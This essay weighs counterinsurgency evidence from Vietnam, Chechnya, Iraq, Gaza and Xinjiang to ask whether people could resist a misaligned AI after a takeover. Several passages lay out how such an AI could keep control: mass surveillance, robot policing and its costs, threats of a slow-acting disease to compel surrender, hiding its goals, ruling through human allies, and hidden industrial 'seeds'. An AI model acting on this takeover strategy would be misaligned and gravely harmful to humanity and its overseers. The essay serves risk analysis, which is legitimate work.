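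Comparing hamlets on either side of these cutoffs showed that going from no bombing to the average amount made a village 27 percentage points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad, which 38 percent of the sample had. It also made an active communist political organization more likely, by 25 points, and an attack on local forces, officials or civilians, by 9 points. Bombing also weakened the government the Americans were trying to build. Local authorities became 25 points less likely to collect taxes, and access to primary school fell by 16 points.

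As a check, Dell and Querubin looked at a trial period in 1969 when the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them out. The cutoffs made no difference then, which is strong evidence that the later effects came from the bombing. They also found little sign that bombing one village merely moved the insurgents to another.

The second comparison was between hamlets on either side of the boundary between two military regions. In one region the US Marines placed troops in villages and ran development programs, while in the other the Army relied on heavy firepower and raids. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region had fewer Viet Cong attacks, and people there thought better of the Americans and of their own government. The Army and the Marines differed in other ways too, so this result is less certain than the one about bombing.

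Kindness does not necessarily win these wars. Hazelton's *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy* argues that American efforts to calm other countries' internal conflicts through political reform are unlikely to succeed. The Marines also kept armed men in the village, which gave informers the protection they need according to Kalyvas's theory.

The Vietnam studies also measure whether bombing helped in particular places, not whether the side that bombed could win. The South Vietnamese government gained ground across the country in late 1969 while the bombing continued. The bombing seems to have made these gains harder to achieve without preventing them.

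### Shelling in Chechnya

The most important contrary evidence comes from Russia's second war in Chechnya, which began in 1999. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) studied 159 artillery strikes that hit villages and towns between 2000 and 2005 and killed at least 265 people.

The shelling was close to random. One base followed Russian doctrine by firing at irregular times and places, to make it dangerous for insurgents to move around. Most of the fire from the other base came from accidents and drunken soldiers. Lyall still matched each shelled village with one that had not been shelled but was similar in population, poverty, terrain, earlier insurgent attacks and earlier Russian raids. He then counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

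The average number of attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages, and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The fall in the shelled villages was larger by about half an attack per village, or 24 percent of their earlier average. Across all the strikes, this comes to roughly 81 fewer attacks, though the plausible range is wide, from 28 to 136. Villages within five kilometers showed no sign that insurgents had moved their attacks there.

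Lyall suggests that shelling can divide rebels from the people they live among. Villagers see that the rebels can't protect them and that rebel attacks may bring more shells, so they press the rebels to stop. Heavier violence can also empty the countryside and leave the rebels without food, taxes or recruits. He cites a Viet Cong official in Dinh Tuong province who said people hated the Americans but were also frightened, and so moved to government camps. Across South Vietnam, Dell and Querubin found at most limited migration out of bombed places, so Dinh Tuong may have been unusual.

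### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. An area may have few insurgent attacks because the rebels are beaten, or because they rule it and have nobody to attack. Kocher and colleagues therefore think control is a better measure than attacks. Their point would explain the difference only if shelled Chechen villages became rebel strongholds, which seems unlikely because the insurgency shrank from perhaps 10,000–12,000 fighters at the start of the war to between 500 and 750 in 2005.

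The insurgents also differed in how much influence villagers had over them. Most Chechen groups drew their fighters from a single village and depended on their neighbors, who could pressure them. The Viet Cong had a national organization and North Vietnam behind it, so a frightened village had little hope of persuading them to leave. Russia also had nearly 80,000 soldiers in an area about the size of New Jersey. A Chechen who wanted to abandon the rebels had a Russian or allied force nearby to surrender to, but in Vietnam the government had no presence in many of the bombed hamlets.

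The short period measured is another possible reason. The son of a man killed by a shell may leave the district and take revenge a year later, which a 90-day count of attacks in nearby villages would miss. Lyall warns against drawing conclusions about a whole war's outcome from such a short period, and notes that a gentler policy might have reduced attacks even more.

The amount of violence may also matter. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes a study by the political scientist Yuri Zhukov, who examined Chechnya from 2000 to 2012 and checked his results against data from 71 other countries. He found that governments did worst when they used a moderate amount of repression. Moderate violence angers people but leaves rebels able to fight back, while very heavy violence can destroy that ability. If this is right, the Vietnam studies may cover only the range in which more violence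 increases resistance, before resistance starts to fall.

That possibility matters for AI takeover because a hostile AI might go well beyond anything the Americans did. Dell and Querubin say their study can't show what nuclear weapons would have done in Vietnam.

### When mass violence has worked

Downes (2007), in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, examines when governments have beaten insurgents by attacking civilians. He argues that this is more likely to work when the population that supports the insurgents is small, the area is small, and the insurgents have no refuge or supplies abroad. A government can then lock up, drive out or kill enough supporters to isolate the insurgents.

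His main case is the Boer War in South Africa. Britain captured the capitals of the two Boer republics in 1900, but Boer horsemen kept fighting as guerrillas. The British burned about 30,000 farmhouses, divided the country with barbed wire and thousands of small forts, and put Boer and African civilians in camps. Disease and hunger in the camps killed about 28,000 Boers, most of them children, and at least 14,000 Black Africans. The last Boer commanders surrendered in May 1902, partly because they feared that their people would not survive.

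Britain had an elected government, a free press and a loud opposition that condemned these methods, and it used them anyway. Its brutality broke the guerrillas, but Britain still chose to govern through the people it had defeated. The peace terms promised the Boers eventual self-government, and in 1910 a former Boer general became the first prime minister of a united South Africa.

In 1971, Pakistan's military government failed to crush a separatist movement in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, despite using violence that Military Strategy Magazine counts among the worst genocides in history. About ten million people fled to India, which armed the rebels and then invaded. The Pakistani army in the east surrendered in December.

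The table compares these cases with the earlier ones.

| War | Did the stronger side answer to voters? | Outside help for the insurgents | Result for the stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boer War, guerrilla phase | Yes | Very little | Won, then conceded self-government |
| Western Ukraine and the Baltic states | No | Very little | Won, held for about four decades |
| East Pakistan, 1971 | No | Refuge, arms and an invasion | Lost |
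| Soviet war in Afghanistan | No | Refuge and arms | Withdrew, ally fell later |
| Sri Lanka, final phase | Yes | Money from abroad, few arms by the end | Won |

In these five wars, the outcome correlates closely with whether the insurgents had outside help, but not with whether the occupier had voters. Five wars chosen because they are interesting are weak evidence by themselves, but insurgents without sanctuary also rarely won in RAND's larger sample.

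Even after a successful campaign of terror, a government can still need the same level of force to survive. Bashar al-Assad bombed and gassed his way to apparent victory in most of Syria, with help from Russia and Iran. In late 2024 rebels attacked while both allies were busy elsewhere, Assad's soldiers abandoned their posts, and the regime fell in less than two weeks.

### Ruthlessness and the two sides' claims

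The Soviet police subdued a hidden enemy in western Ukraine with informers and paper files, so skeptics cannot say that doing this is very hard for anyone, however strong. But they have a good reply to people who think the Americans were simply too gentle. The Soviet war in Afghanistan supports that reply better than either American war does, because a brutal dictatorship killed or drove out a large part of the population and still did not win.

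People who argue that an AI would win have to give up the idea that having no voters and no conscience would be enough. An unrestrained occupier that can't tell rebels from everyone else may keep creating new rebels. Shulman never quite said that lacking restraint would be enough, and the research makes his point about using phones and cameras to find rebels more important than his point about American scruples.

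Downes's conditions are mixed for an AI. A complete takeover would leave its enemies without outside help, like the Soviet Union's enemies in its western borderlands. But the AI would face billions of people, whereas the Boer republics had only a few hundred thousand Boers. Whether being so numerous protected people would depend on how many machines the AI could spare to watch them.

A very ruthless AI might also have trouble making its threats work. The Soviets could tell Ukrainian farmers that they would probably live if they informed on the rebels and joined the collective farm, and enough farmers believed it. If people thought an AI intended to kill them all eventually, obeying would seem no safer than fighting. To rule by fear, the AI would have to convince people that it would spare those who obeyed, and it would probably have to spare them for as long as it needed their obedience.

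## Whether machines could find and police resisters

Occupiers usually know too little about who the insurgents are and have too few people to guard everyone else. Each shortage makes the other worse, because informers need protection, and soldiers who don't know whom to look for have to guard every road and market.

Shulman thinks AI would end both shortages. In his 2023 reply to Patel, he said AI would be "overwhelmingly strong" at suppressing insurgency. Billions of people already carry smartphones, and he thinks the world has enough cameras and microphones to monitor everyone. An AI with abundant machine labor could use some of it to review the recordings and see what each person was doing. Satellites and other sensors would find anyone without a phone. The AI would then need only enough force nearby to deal with that one person.

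Shulman's claim is about keeping a population under control after governments have surrendered and the AI controls the sky. He concluded that a rebellion at that stage would fail, and that people would have to prevent a takeover much earlier.

He is right that a shortage of labor has limited surveillance. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and more than 170,000 informers. That was about 16 for every 1,000 East Germans, yet the Stasi could closely follow only a small part of the population.

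Reading large amounts of text has since become much easier. If eight billion people each spoke 15,000 words a day, a month of transcripts would come to about 3.6 quadrillion words. In October 2025 Google said that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens, or word fragments, a month. A word is usually a bit more than one token, so reading everything that everyone says would mean processing roughly four times as much text as Google already was. Video would take far more processing. Even so, getting the recordings and working out what they mean now look like bigger obstacles than the labor of reading.

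### Twenty guards for every thousand people

The best-known estimate of how many guards an occupier needs comes from *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) by James Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND. He argued that the number depends on how many people live in a country and very little on how many of them are guerrillas. Much of the force has to protect the population and cut the guerrillas off from it, so a larger population requires a larger force even if the guerrillas are few. If he is right, humanity's large population would help it even if only a small minority were willing to fight.

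The table gives some of his cases and scales each ratio up to the world's population.

| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 people | Same ratio for eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| US constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 18 million |
| Ordinary US police | 2.3 | 18 million |
| Indian forces in Punjab, 1990s | 5.7 | 46 million |
| US troops in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 53 million |
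| British-led forces in Malaya, 1952 | About 20 | 160 million |
| British forces and police in Northern Ireland | About 20 | 160 million |

Quinlivan offered these cases as illustrations and warned that having enough troops doesn't guarantee success. The figure of 20 per 1,000 people became a rule of thumb later. He applied it to Iraq in a 2003 essay quoted by OxBlog (2003). Iraq had nearly 25 million people, so it would have needed 500,000 foreign troops at any one time, drawn from a pool of 2.5 million because soldiers have to go home, rest and retrain. The same calculation for the whole world gives 160 million guards on duty and a pool of 800 million, a tenth of humanity. No human conqueror could raise that army without recruiting most of it from the conquered.

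The rule itself is doubtful, though. In a 2011 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman compared 171 counterinsurgency campaigns fought since World War I. Counterinsurgents with more troops per inhabitant did somewhat better, but he found no threshold, at 20 per 1,000 or elsewhere, at which success became much more likely. Woodford's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2016) reports that studies generally agree that more manpower goes with better results. American military doctrine later dropped the figure of 20, as the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) records.

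Vietnam is a good reason to doubt the figure of 160 million. South Vietnam had roughly 17 million people in 1969, so there were about 30 American troops per 1,000 people, not counting the South Vietnamese army. In Afghanistan, the American peak was below 4 per 1,000. The United States failed at both ratios, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the size of the task.

### If the guards were machines

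Under the newer doctrine that the Dupuy Institute quotes, planners should allow for technology when they count forces. For an AI with robots, that allowance could be very large.

If a soldier is on duty for 12 hours a day and a robot could work for 20, then 96 million robots would supply as many hours as 160 million soldiers. The robots would need repairs and spare parts, but they wouldn't have to go home between tours, so no robots would be needed to match the other 640 million soldiers in the pool. The world builds close to 96 million cars and trucks a year. At an assumed price of $20,000 each, the robots would cost about $1.9 trillion, less than the world's governments spent on their militaries in 2024.

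No robot sold at that price can do everything a soldier does, and existing factories could not make 96 million such robots. But if fixed cameras did most of the watching and robots came only when something happened, the ratio might be closer to that of ordinary police, in which case 11 million robots would be enough.

Losses would also matter much less. If resisters destroyed a tenth of the 96 million robots every year, replacing them would cost about $190 billion a year, well below what the United States spends on defense. A wrecked robot would leave no grieving family to turn against the war, and the AI controlling it could keep running on computers elsewhere.

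Insurgents would then have to win by making robots too expensive to replace. If they could destroy a $20,000 robot with a $500 weapon, each loss would cost the AI forty times what it cost them. That would be an excellent ratio for insurgents as wealthy as the AI, but a poor one for people in hidden workshops fighting an AI that owned most of the world's factories. The strategy would work best while chips and batteries were scarce, since those in a destroyed robot would be lost.

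### Why more machines have gone with more defeats

Armies have been adding machines for a century, and they have become worse at defeating insurgents. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) covers 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005 in which the rebels used guerrilla tactics and there were at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers won 81 percent of the wars before World War I and 40 percent of those after it.

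To measure mechanization, they divided the number of soldiers in a country's military by its number of tanks, armored carriers and similar vehicles in the year before the war. They had figures for 167 wars since 1918. The least mechanized quarter had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanized quarter had between 11 and 108.

Governments in the most mechanized group had about half the estimated chance of winning of those in the least mechanized group, after accounting for foreign support for the rebels, terrain, distance, type of government and whether the government was a foreign occupier. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible reduction of anywhere from 7 to 89 percent. Since 1945, governments that used more than 25 helicopters in a war won 4 of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103. However, governments may send helicopters to wars that are already going badly, so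 the helicopters may not explain all of this difference.

Lyall and Wilson's explanation is that machines cut an army off from local knowledge. Nineteenth-century armies bought or stole food wherever they were, often brutally, but they had to deal with local people every day and learned who was who. A mechanized army gets its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and uses many of its soldiers to run and repair vehicles. The result is what Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation". The army can't tell insurgents from everyone else, so it punishes the wrong people.

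They looked for this process in two American divisions that occupied neighboring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had an armored vehicle for every ten soldiers, and the 101st had one vehicle, usually an unarmored Humvee, for every 68. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The 4th and its attached units had many more soldiers but averaged 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles. One officer said that soldiers could not make eye contact from a vehicle going 20 or 30 miles an hour.

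The 101st Airborne Division received no tips from Iraqis in a typical week in May 2003 but about 370 a week by January 2004. It arrested 11 people a day on average, compared with 33 for the 4th Infantry Division. The army's inspector general found that the 4th was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers couldn't tell who mattered. The 4th also faced the highest known rate of attacks of any American division in Iraq.

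The comparison is only suggestive, because the 4th's area included Saddam Hussein's birthplace, Tikrit, and might have been more hostile under any division. Much of the evidence also comes from the 101st's own records.

In *Rage and the Machines*, a later study of conflicts from 1989 to 2016, Mehrl (2023) found no relationship between how mechanized an army was and how many civilians it killed. If mechanized armies couldn't tell rebels from civilians, they should have killed more civilians. Rebels did kill more civilians when they faced a more mechanized army. Mehrl suggests that stronger government forces make civilians less willing to help the rebels, who then turn to coercion.

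In Iraq from 2004 to 2008, mechanized American and British units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot, according to research by the American officer Ryan Van Wie and Jacob Walden. They think crews behind armor can take longer to decide whether to shoot. They also argue that how commanders use their troops matters more than how many vehicles they have. An armored brigade in Ramadi in 2006 and 2007 used its tanks to clear insurgents from the city, then put more soldiers on foot and built 12 outposts among the residents. Attacks fell steadily during the brigade's nine months there.

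### Machines that gather knowledge

Lyall and Wilson's lesson applies directly to an AI that patrolled in armored robots and knew only what it saw from the street, but much less to one that listened through people's phones. The vehicles in their study replaced soldiers who would have talked to people, whereas phones and cameras would let an occupier observe daily life more closely than any foot patrol could.

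An AI would also avoid some of the difficulties that the two divisions had. Governments since 1945 have done worse where people speak more languages, and current AI models handle most widely spoken languages well. Near the end of the 101st's tour, Iraqis stopped talking to its soldiers because they did not yet trust the division that would replace it. An AI that never rotated home would not have this problem.

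The 101st also lost more soldiers in gaining its knowledge, 84 to the 4th's 34, and Lyall and Wilson see a trade-off between protecting soldiers and learning from the population. An AI that accepted losing robots could send them everywhere on foot. If Van Wie is right about armor, a robot with no life to protect could wait longer than any soldier before shooting.

But much of what the 101st learned came from people who chose to tell it. A tip includes a neighbor's judgment about who is dangerous, which a recording doesn't. People who know a machine is listening will also be careful about what they say near it. What a willing informer would have told it, an AI would have to infer from people's behavior. It might become very good at this, but neither study can show how good, because none of the armies they cover had such a tool.

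### What recent wars and police states show

Starting in 2019, near the end of the war in Afghanistan, American intelligence officers there built Raven Sentry, an AI model that used news reports, social media, weather and commercial satellite images to forecast attacks on district and provincial centers. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who described the project in 2024, reports that its forecasts were about 70 percent accurate by October 2020. The model was about as accurate as human analysts and much faster. But it forecast where attacks were likely and did not identify the people planning them, and better warnings could not make Afghan soldiers stay at their posts. The Americans shut it down when they left the country.

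Gaza is a more demanding test. Israel controlled the airspace of this small territory of about two million people and watched it constantly with drones. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers accepted its results although they knew they were wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day on Microsoft's servers.

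Israel killed most of Hamas's senior commanders and destroyed much of Gaza, yet Hamas kept hostages hidden there for two years. The last 20 living hostages came home in October 2025 through a ceasefire agreement, and Hamas gunmen were policing the streets again within days. Hamas's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, evaded the search for a year before an ordinary patrol ran into him. The war shows that listening to a whole population and controlling the sky are not enough to find everyone. It didn't test what an unrestrained AI could do, because Hamas had hundreds of kilometers of tunnels and Israel had to consider the hostages' lives.

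By most estimates, drones were causing the majority of casualties in the war in Ukraine by 2025, and soldiers near the front could hardly move in the open. This supports Shulman's view that machines can make it deadly to resist above ground. But drones also help the weaker side. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 drones, hidden in trucks and driven deep into Russia, to damage bombers at air bases as far away as Siberia. People living under an AI would lack the government and factories that Ukraine has to support such operations.

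Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, comes closest to what Shulman describes. Since about 2016 the government has combined cameras, checkpoints and phone inspections in a system that picks out people for the police to investigate. According to a leaked document, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and arrested another 706. The Chinese government says the region has had no terrorist attacks since the end of 2016.

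China needed a great deal of human labor to do this. It advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs in Xinjiang, a region of about 25 million people, in 2016 and 2017, and sent more than a million officials to stay in local homes. It had also governed the region for decades, and no foreign army or government was arming the Uyghurs. Surveillance worked far better in Xinjiang, where police were already stationed throughout the region, than in Gaza, where Israeli soldiers were absent from much of the territory for much of the war. This fits Kalyvas's view that control produces information. It also means Shulman's conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that the AI already has control.

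### False alarms

Even a very accurate system would accuse many innocent people if it watched everyone. Suppose one person in a thousand is an active resister, or eight million worldwide, and the AI correctly flags 99 percent of resisters and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 7.9 million resisters and 80 million innocent people, so about ten out of every eleven people it flagged would be innocent.

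If the AI punished all of them, it would repeat the 4th Infantry Division's mistake on a vast scale and give people the reason to rebel that Kalyvas describes.

Shulman could fairly answer that an AI with abundant labor would investigate each flagged person again before acting. A second check with the same accuracy would leave about 7.8 million resisters and 0.8 million innocent people, so about nine out of ten of those still flagged would be resisters. A human police force could never investigate 88 million people properly, but an AI might.

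The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same phone records, one innocent coincidence could cause an error in both. Resisters could also cause mistakes deliberately by making loyal people look guilty, much as informers in many wars have denounced personal rivals. Whether this would help them depends on how many mistakes the AI would accept. An AI that needed obedience would have to be careful, but one willing to confine everyone it suspected might tolerate a very high error rate.

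### Staying out of sight

People can also leave their phones behind. Osama bin Laden lived for years in a large house in Pakistan that had no telephone or internet connection, and the United States took almost a decade to find him after he escaped from Afghanistan. It eventually traced one of his couriers to the house, where the missing phone line added to analysts' suspicions.

An AI could treat silence as a clue in the same way, but silence is common. About 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, according to the UN's International Telecommunication Union, most of them because they are poor or live in remote places. The AI would learn little about these people from phones, so it would have to visit them or put its own sensors where they live.

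Hiding also limits what resisters can do. Bin Laden stayed hidden by rarely going out and by communicating slowly through couriers, which made it hard to run an organization. People living that way could survive for a long time without being much of a threat. To take back control, a resistance would have to recruit strangers, move supplies and coordinate attacks, all of which an AI could notice.

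### Power, networks and factories

The skeptics' best reply may be that all this machinery needs electricity, communications and a steady supply of parts. Lyall and Wilson point out that armies which relied on railways had to use many of their soldiers to guard the tracks. An AI would have to protect power plants, cables, data centers and chip factories. A supplier with its own interests can also interrupt surveillance, as Microsoft did in September 2025 when it responded to the Guardian report by cutting off some of the Israeli unit's services. An AI could lose services in the same way while people still ran the companies it relied on.

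Sabotage might not be enough, however. Russia has attacked Ukraine's power grid with missiles and drones since October 2022, causing long blackouts, but Ukraine has kept repairing the grid and kept fighting. Resisters' weapons would be much weaker than Russia's. An AI could also give its most important sites their own power supplies and let the grid fail. People depend on electricity for water, food and heat, so a long blackout might hurt the resisters' own supporters before it hurt the AI.

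Advanced chips are probably a weaker point than electricity. Only a handful of companies can make them, and a damaged factory could take years to replace. But the robots and computers an AI already had would keep working, so resisters would have to stop new factories from opening until the old machines wore out.

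## Whether an AI would need to hold humanity at all

The United States tried to govern South Vietnam and Afghanistan through local allies, so it needed people there to serve as soldiers, officials and informers. A misaligned AI might need much less from people. Their power over it would depend on how much of its work they still did.

### While people still do the work

People currently do nearly all the physical work that AI depends on. They mine the quartz for computer chips, run the power stations and repair the machines in chip factories. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to keep today's AI systems running. She gave this figure in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who doubts that a rogue AI could overcome its material disadvantage.

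In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures an industry's dependence on people by asking how far its output would fall if no human worked in it. In every major industry the answer has always been 100 percent. Tractors help farmers grow far more food, but they would grow none without farmers. She calls the point at which machines could barely keep an industry going by themselves "adequacy". Until then, a general strike could stop an AI's industry completely. At "supremacy", a much later point, removing the people would raise output, so a strike would help the AI.

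Strikes against human occupiers have had mixed results. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, because Germany had fallen behind on its reparations. Miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and the German government printed money to support them. The occupiers at first got much less coal than they wanted, but the printing helped destroy the currency, and Germany called off the resistance in September. In a complete takeover, strikers would have no government to support them.

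A more brutal occupier can also make unwilling people work. By 1944 Nazi Germany had more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war on its farms and in its mines and factories, most of whom it had brought there by force. And an AI would not need everyone. If 40 million people could keep it running, 199 out of every 200 people could refuse without stopping it. In practice it would need more than 40 million, because somebody has to feed the workers. The workers would also have to be in the right places. Lee points out that if the AI needed something from a mine in Chile, someone would have to be at that mine.

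Skilled workers would have a lot of leverage for such a small group. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is held by people who look after particular machines. Those people could also do damage while seeming to cooperate, since a slightly wrong setting looks like an ordinary fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it is profitable, or that AIs will work it out by trial and error. An AI that watched engineers through cameras would also learn how to do the work without them.

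Patel asked Shulman whether relying on global supply chains would make a hostile AI easy to disrupt. Shulman thought this would help humans a little, mostly against an AI that revealed itself early, because large data centers are easy to find. But he thought such an AI might threaten people in return. If it had a biological weapon that could kill most of humanity, governments might hesitate to destroy its data centers, much as they hesitate to attack a nuclear power.

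The threat is less convincing while the AI still needs workers, because carrying it out would destroy the AI too. Shulman suggests the AI could get around this by releasing a slow-acting disease and protecting only those who surrender. That would make obedience visibly safer than resistance, which is what an occupier's threats have to do in Kalyvas's theory.

### How long the dependence could last

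Skeptics can reply that AIs may need people for a very long time. Lee gives a less than 10 percent chance that AIs could sustain themselves without people within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that they will never be able to.

His main reason is that work in the physical world takes longer than people expect. Around 2020 he wrote about a company whose sidewalk robots delivered lunches on a university campus. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere, but six years later they weren't. He also thinks humanoid robots still have much clumsier hands than humans and break down too often to compete with a human body, which can work for decades. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years after someone has a good prototype to build 100 million to a billion affordable robots.

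Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in January 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might come within five. She thinks poor control limits robots more than poor bodies do, and that better AI will improve the control. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is more cautious. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real work in real organizations, which limits how fast they can spread.

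*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast industry could grow after AGI arrives, using US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another. Today there is little point in building more factories than workers can staff. If robots could do the work, an economy could put most of its output into making more machines, and Binder calculates that it could double in size about once a year.

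Those machines don't exist yet, so he expects a slower start. Overall production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. If they did nothing else, that many robots could police the world with as many robots per person as the United States has police officers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, expects a faster transition. In September 2025 he told the podcast host Rodriguez that a superintelligence would probably begin by hiring millions of people. It could coach unskilled workers through their phones while it converted car factories to make robots.

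| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2026) | AIs that could survive and multiply if all people died | Possibly within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
| Lee (2026) | The same | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10–20% never |
| Kokotajlo (2025) | AGI, and a robot economy built by superintelligence | Median of 2029 for AGI, then a robot economy within months once superintelligence turns to robotics |
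| Binder (2026) | Growth after AGI, with no date for AGI itself | Several years for production to double, approaching yearly doubling once automated |

Some of Lee's evidence comes from businesses that have to make a profit. The delivery robots spread slowly partly because margins were thin, and an AI that wanted to be free of people might accept a loss. His points about hands and repairs don't depend on profit, though. Much of his disagreement with Cotra is about how much greater intelligence would speed up physical engineering, which nobody has yet been able to test with a superintelligence.

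Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, so the remaining human jobs would hardly slow it. But the people doing those jobs could stop production by refusing to work. They would also be easier to watch, bribe or threaten than a whole population. Cotra says that if an AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough.

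A long period in which AIs depended on people would therefore protect people mainly by giving them time to discover a misaligned AI and stop it. An AI that hid its goals could wait until the period ended. Cotra also thinks AIs might take over and keep control while people still did essential physical work. Shulman thinks a centralized chip supply is useful mainly because it gives governments a chance to regulate AI before a takeover begins.

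### If the AI has no use for people

After Shulman's answer about the Taliban, Patel pointed to another difference between an AI and a human conqueror. Conquerors usually don't kill everyone in a country, because much of the country's value comes from its people. An AI with its own industry might not have that reason to spare them.

Insurgents would lose their main protection against an AI that did not need people. When guerrillas hide among civilians, an occupier has to tell the two apart only if it wants the civilians alive. Selective violence is a way of getting obedience, which an AI that needed nothing from people would not need.

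An AI might also kill people without trying to. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kelsey Piper finds this part of their case convincing. Many things a superintelligence might do would kill people as a side effect, such as running industry that produced enormous amounts of waste heat. Guerrilla tactics would be little help against that.

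However, killing everyone would be very difficult. Michael Vermeer led a RAND team that studied the question in 2025, and he described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team expected to find no convincing way for an AI to cause human extinction, because people are adaptable, numerous and spread out. It considered nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. It could not rule out extinction by the other two, though causing extinction by either means would be immensely hard.

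According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, human help and secrecy for long enough, and the ability to keep operating after human society collapsed. The last is close to Cotra's self-sufficiency. An AI that killed everyone before it had this ability would also destroy itself.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked to wipe out humanity. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the AI has already taken over.

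An AI could also take over without killing everyone. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, but they would be no threat to an AI that ran its own factories.

People's remaining leverage would be the ability to destroy what the AI valued. Shulman thinks this leverage could fail if the AI built a "seed", a small set of hidden facilities with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial economy. The AI could then fight a war that destroyed nearly everything else. But he calls building a seed a very extreme technological demand, because making advanced chips now requires enormous supply chains. Until an AI had a seed, governments with nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy its industry along with their own.

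An AI might spare people anyway, because it had moral limits or because sparing them would take very little of its wealth. Their survival would then depend on the AI's choice.

### Ruling through human allies

An AI with few machines of its own could let people do the fighting and governing. Kokotajlo makes the historical case for this in an essay for AI Impacts about three conquerors who began with very small forces.

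Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. When the governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520. He returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors and took the city.

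Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor and later ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital. The Spanish defeated the last resistance in 1572. The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and some local allies, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

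Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico. The conquistadors were also skilled at diplomacy, and knew how to win allies and when they could get away with breaking a promise. He attributes this skill to experience, since the Spanish and Portuguese had conquered places overseas before and their victims had never faced such an invader. An AI might therefore need only a modest advantage over people in weapons and cunning. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up as the real rulers.

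Shulman used the same history to argue that human factions, each acting in its own interest, could carry out much of the subjugation of humanity. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman answered that a government might do so if it feared that a rival would accept the AI's offer of technology first. Even if both rivals preferred that neither accept, each could accept because it didn't trust the other to refuse.

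People might not know which side they were on. Karnofsky suggests in Cold Takes that an AI's human allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see only ordinary private property. Anyone who realized what was happening would have to persuade others who were making money from the arrangement.

The governments in Saigon and Kabul are counterexamples, since both collapsed even though the United States gave them far more than Cortés could give his allies. One difference is that Cortés's most important ally, Tlaxcala, was an established state with its own army and a long-running war against the Aztecs. The Americans were trying to build their allies' armies and much of their governments during the war. The Afghan air force, for example, depended on foreign contractors to maintain its aircraft, and most of those contractors left in the summer of 2021.

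The Americans also wanted allies that could eventually survive without American support. An AI that intended to stay would not need its allies to become independent. Corrupt and unreliable allies would be a serious problem for it only while it depended on them.

Patel also mentioned the East India Company, which conquered much of India with armies made up mostly of Indian soldiers. In 1857 a large part of its Bengal army mutinied and nearly drove the British out of northern India. But other Indian troops and princes stayed loyal, and British rule lasted another 90 years. If people relied on an AI's allies to defect, they would likewise need enough of them to do so at once.

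### Weighing the conquistadors

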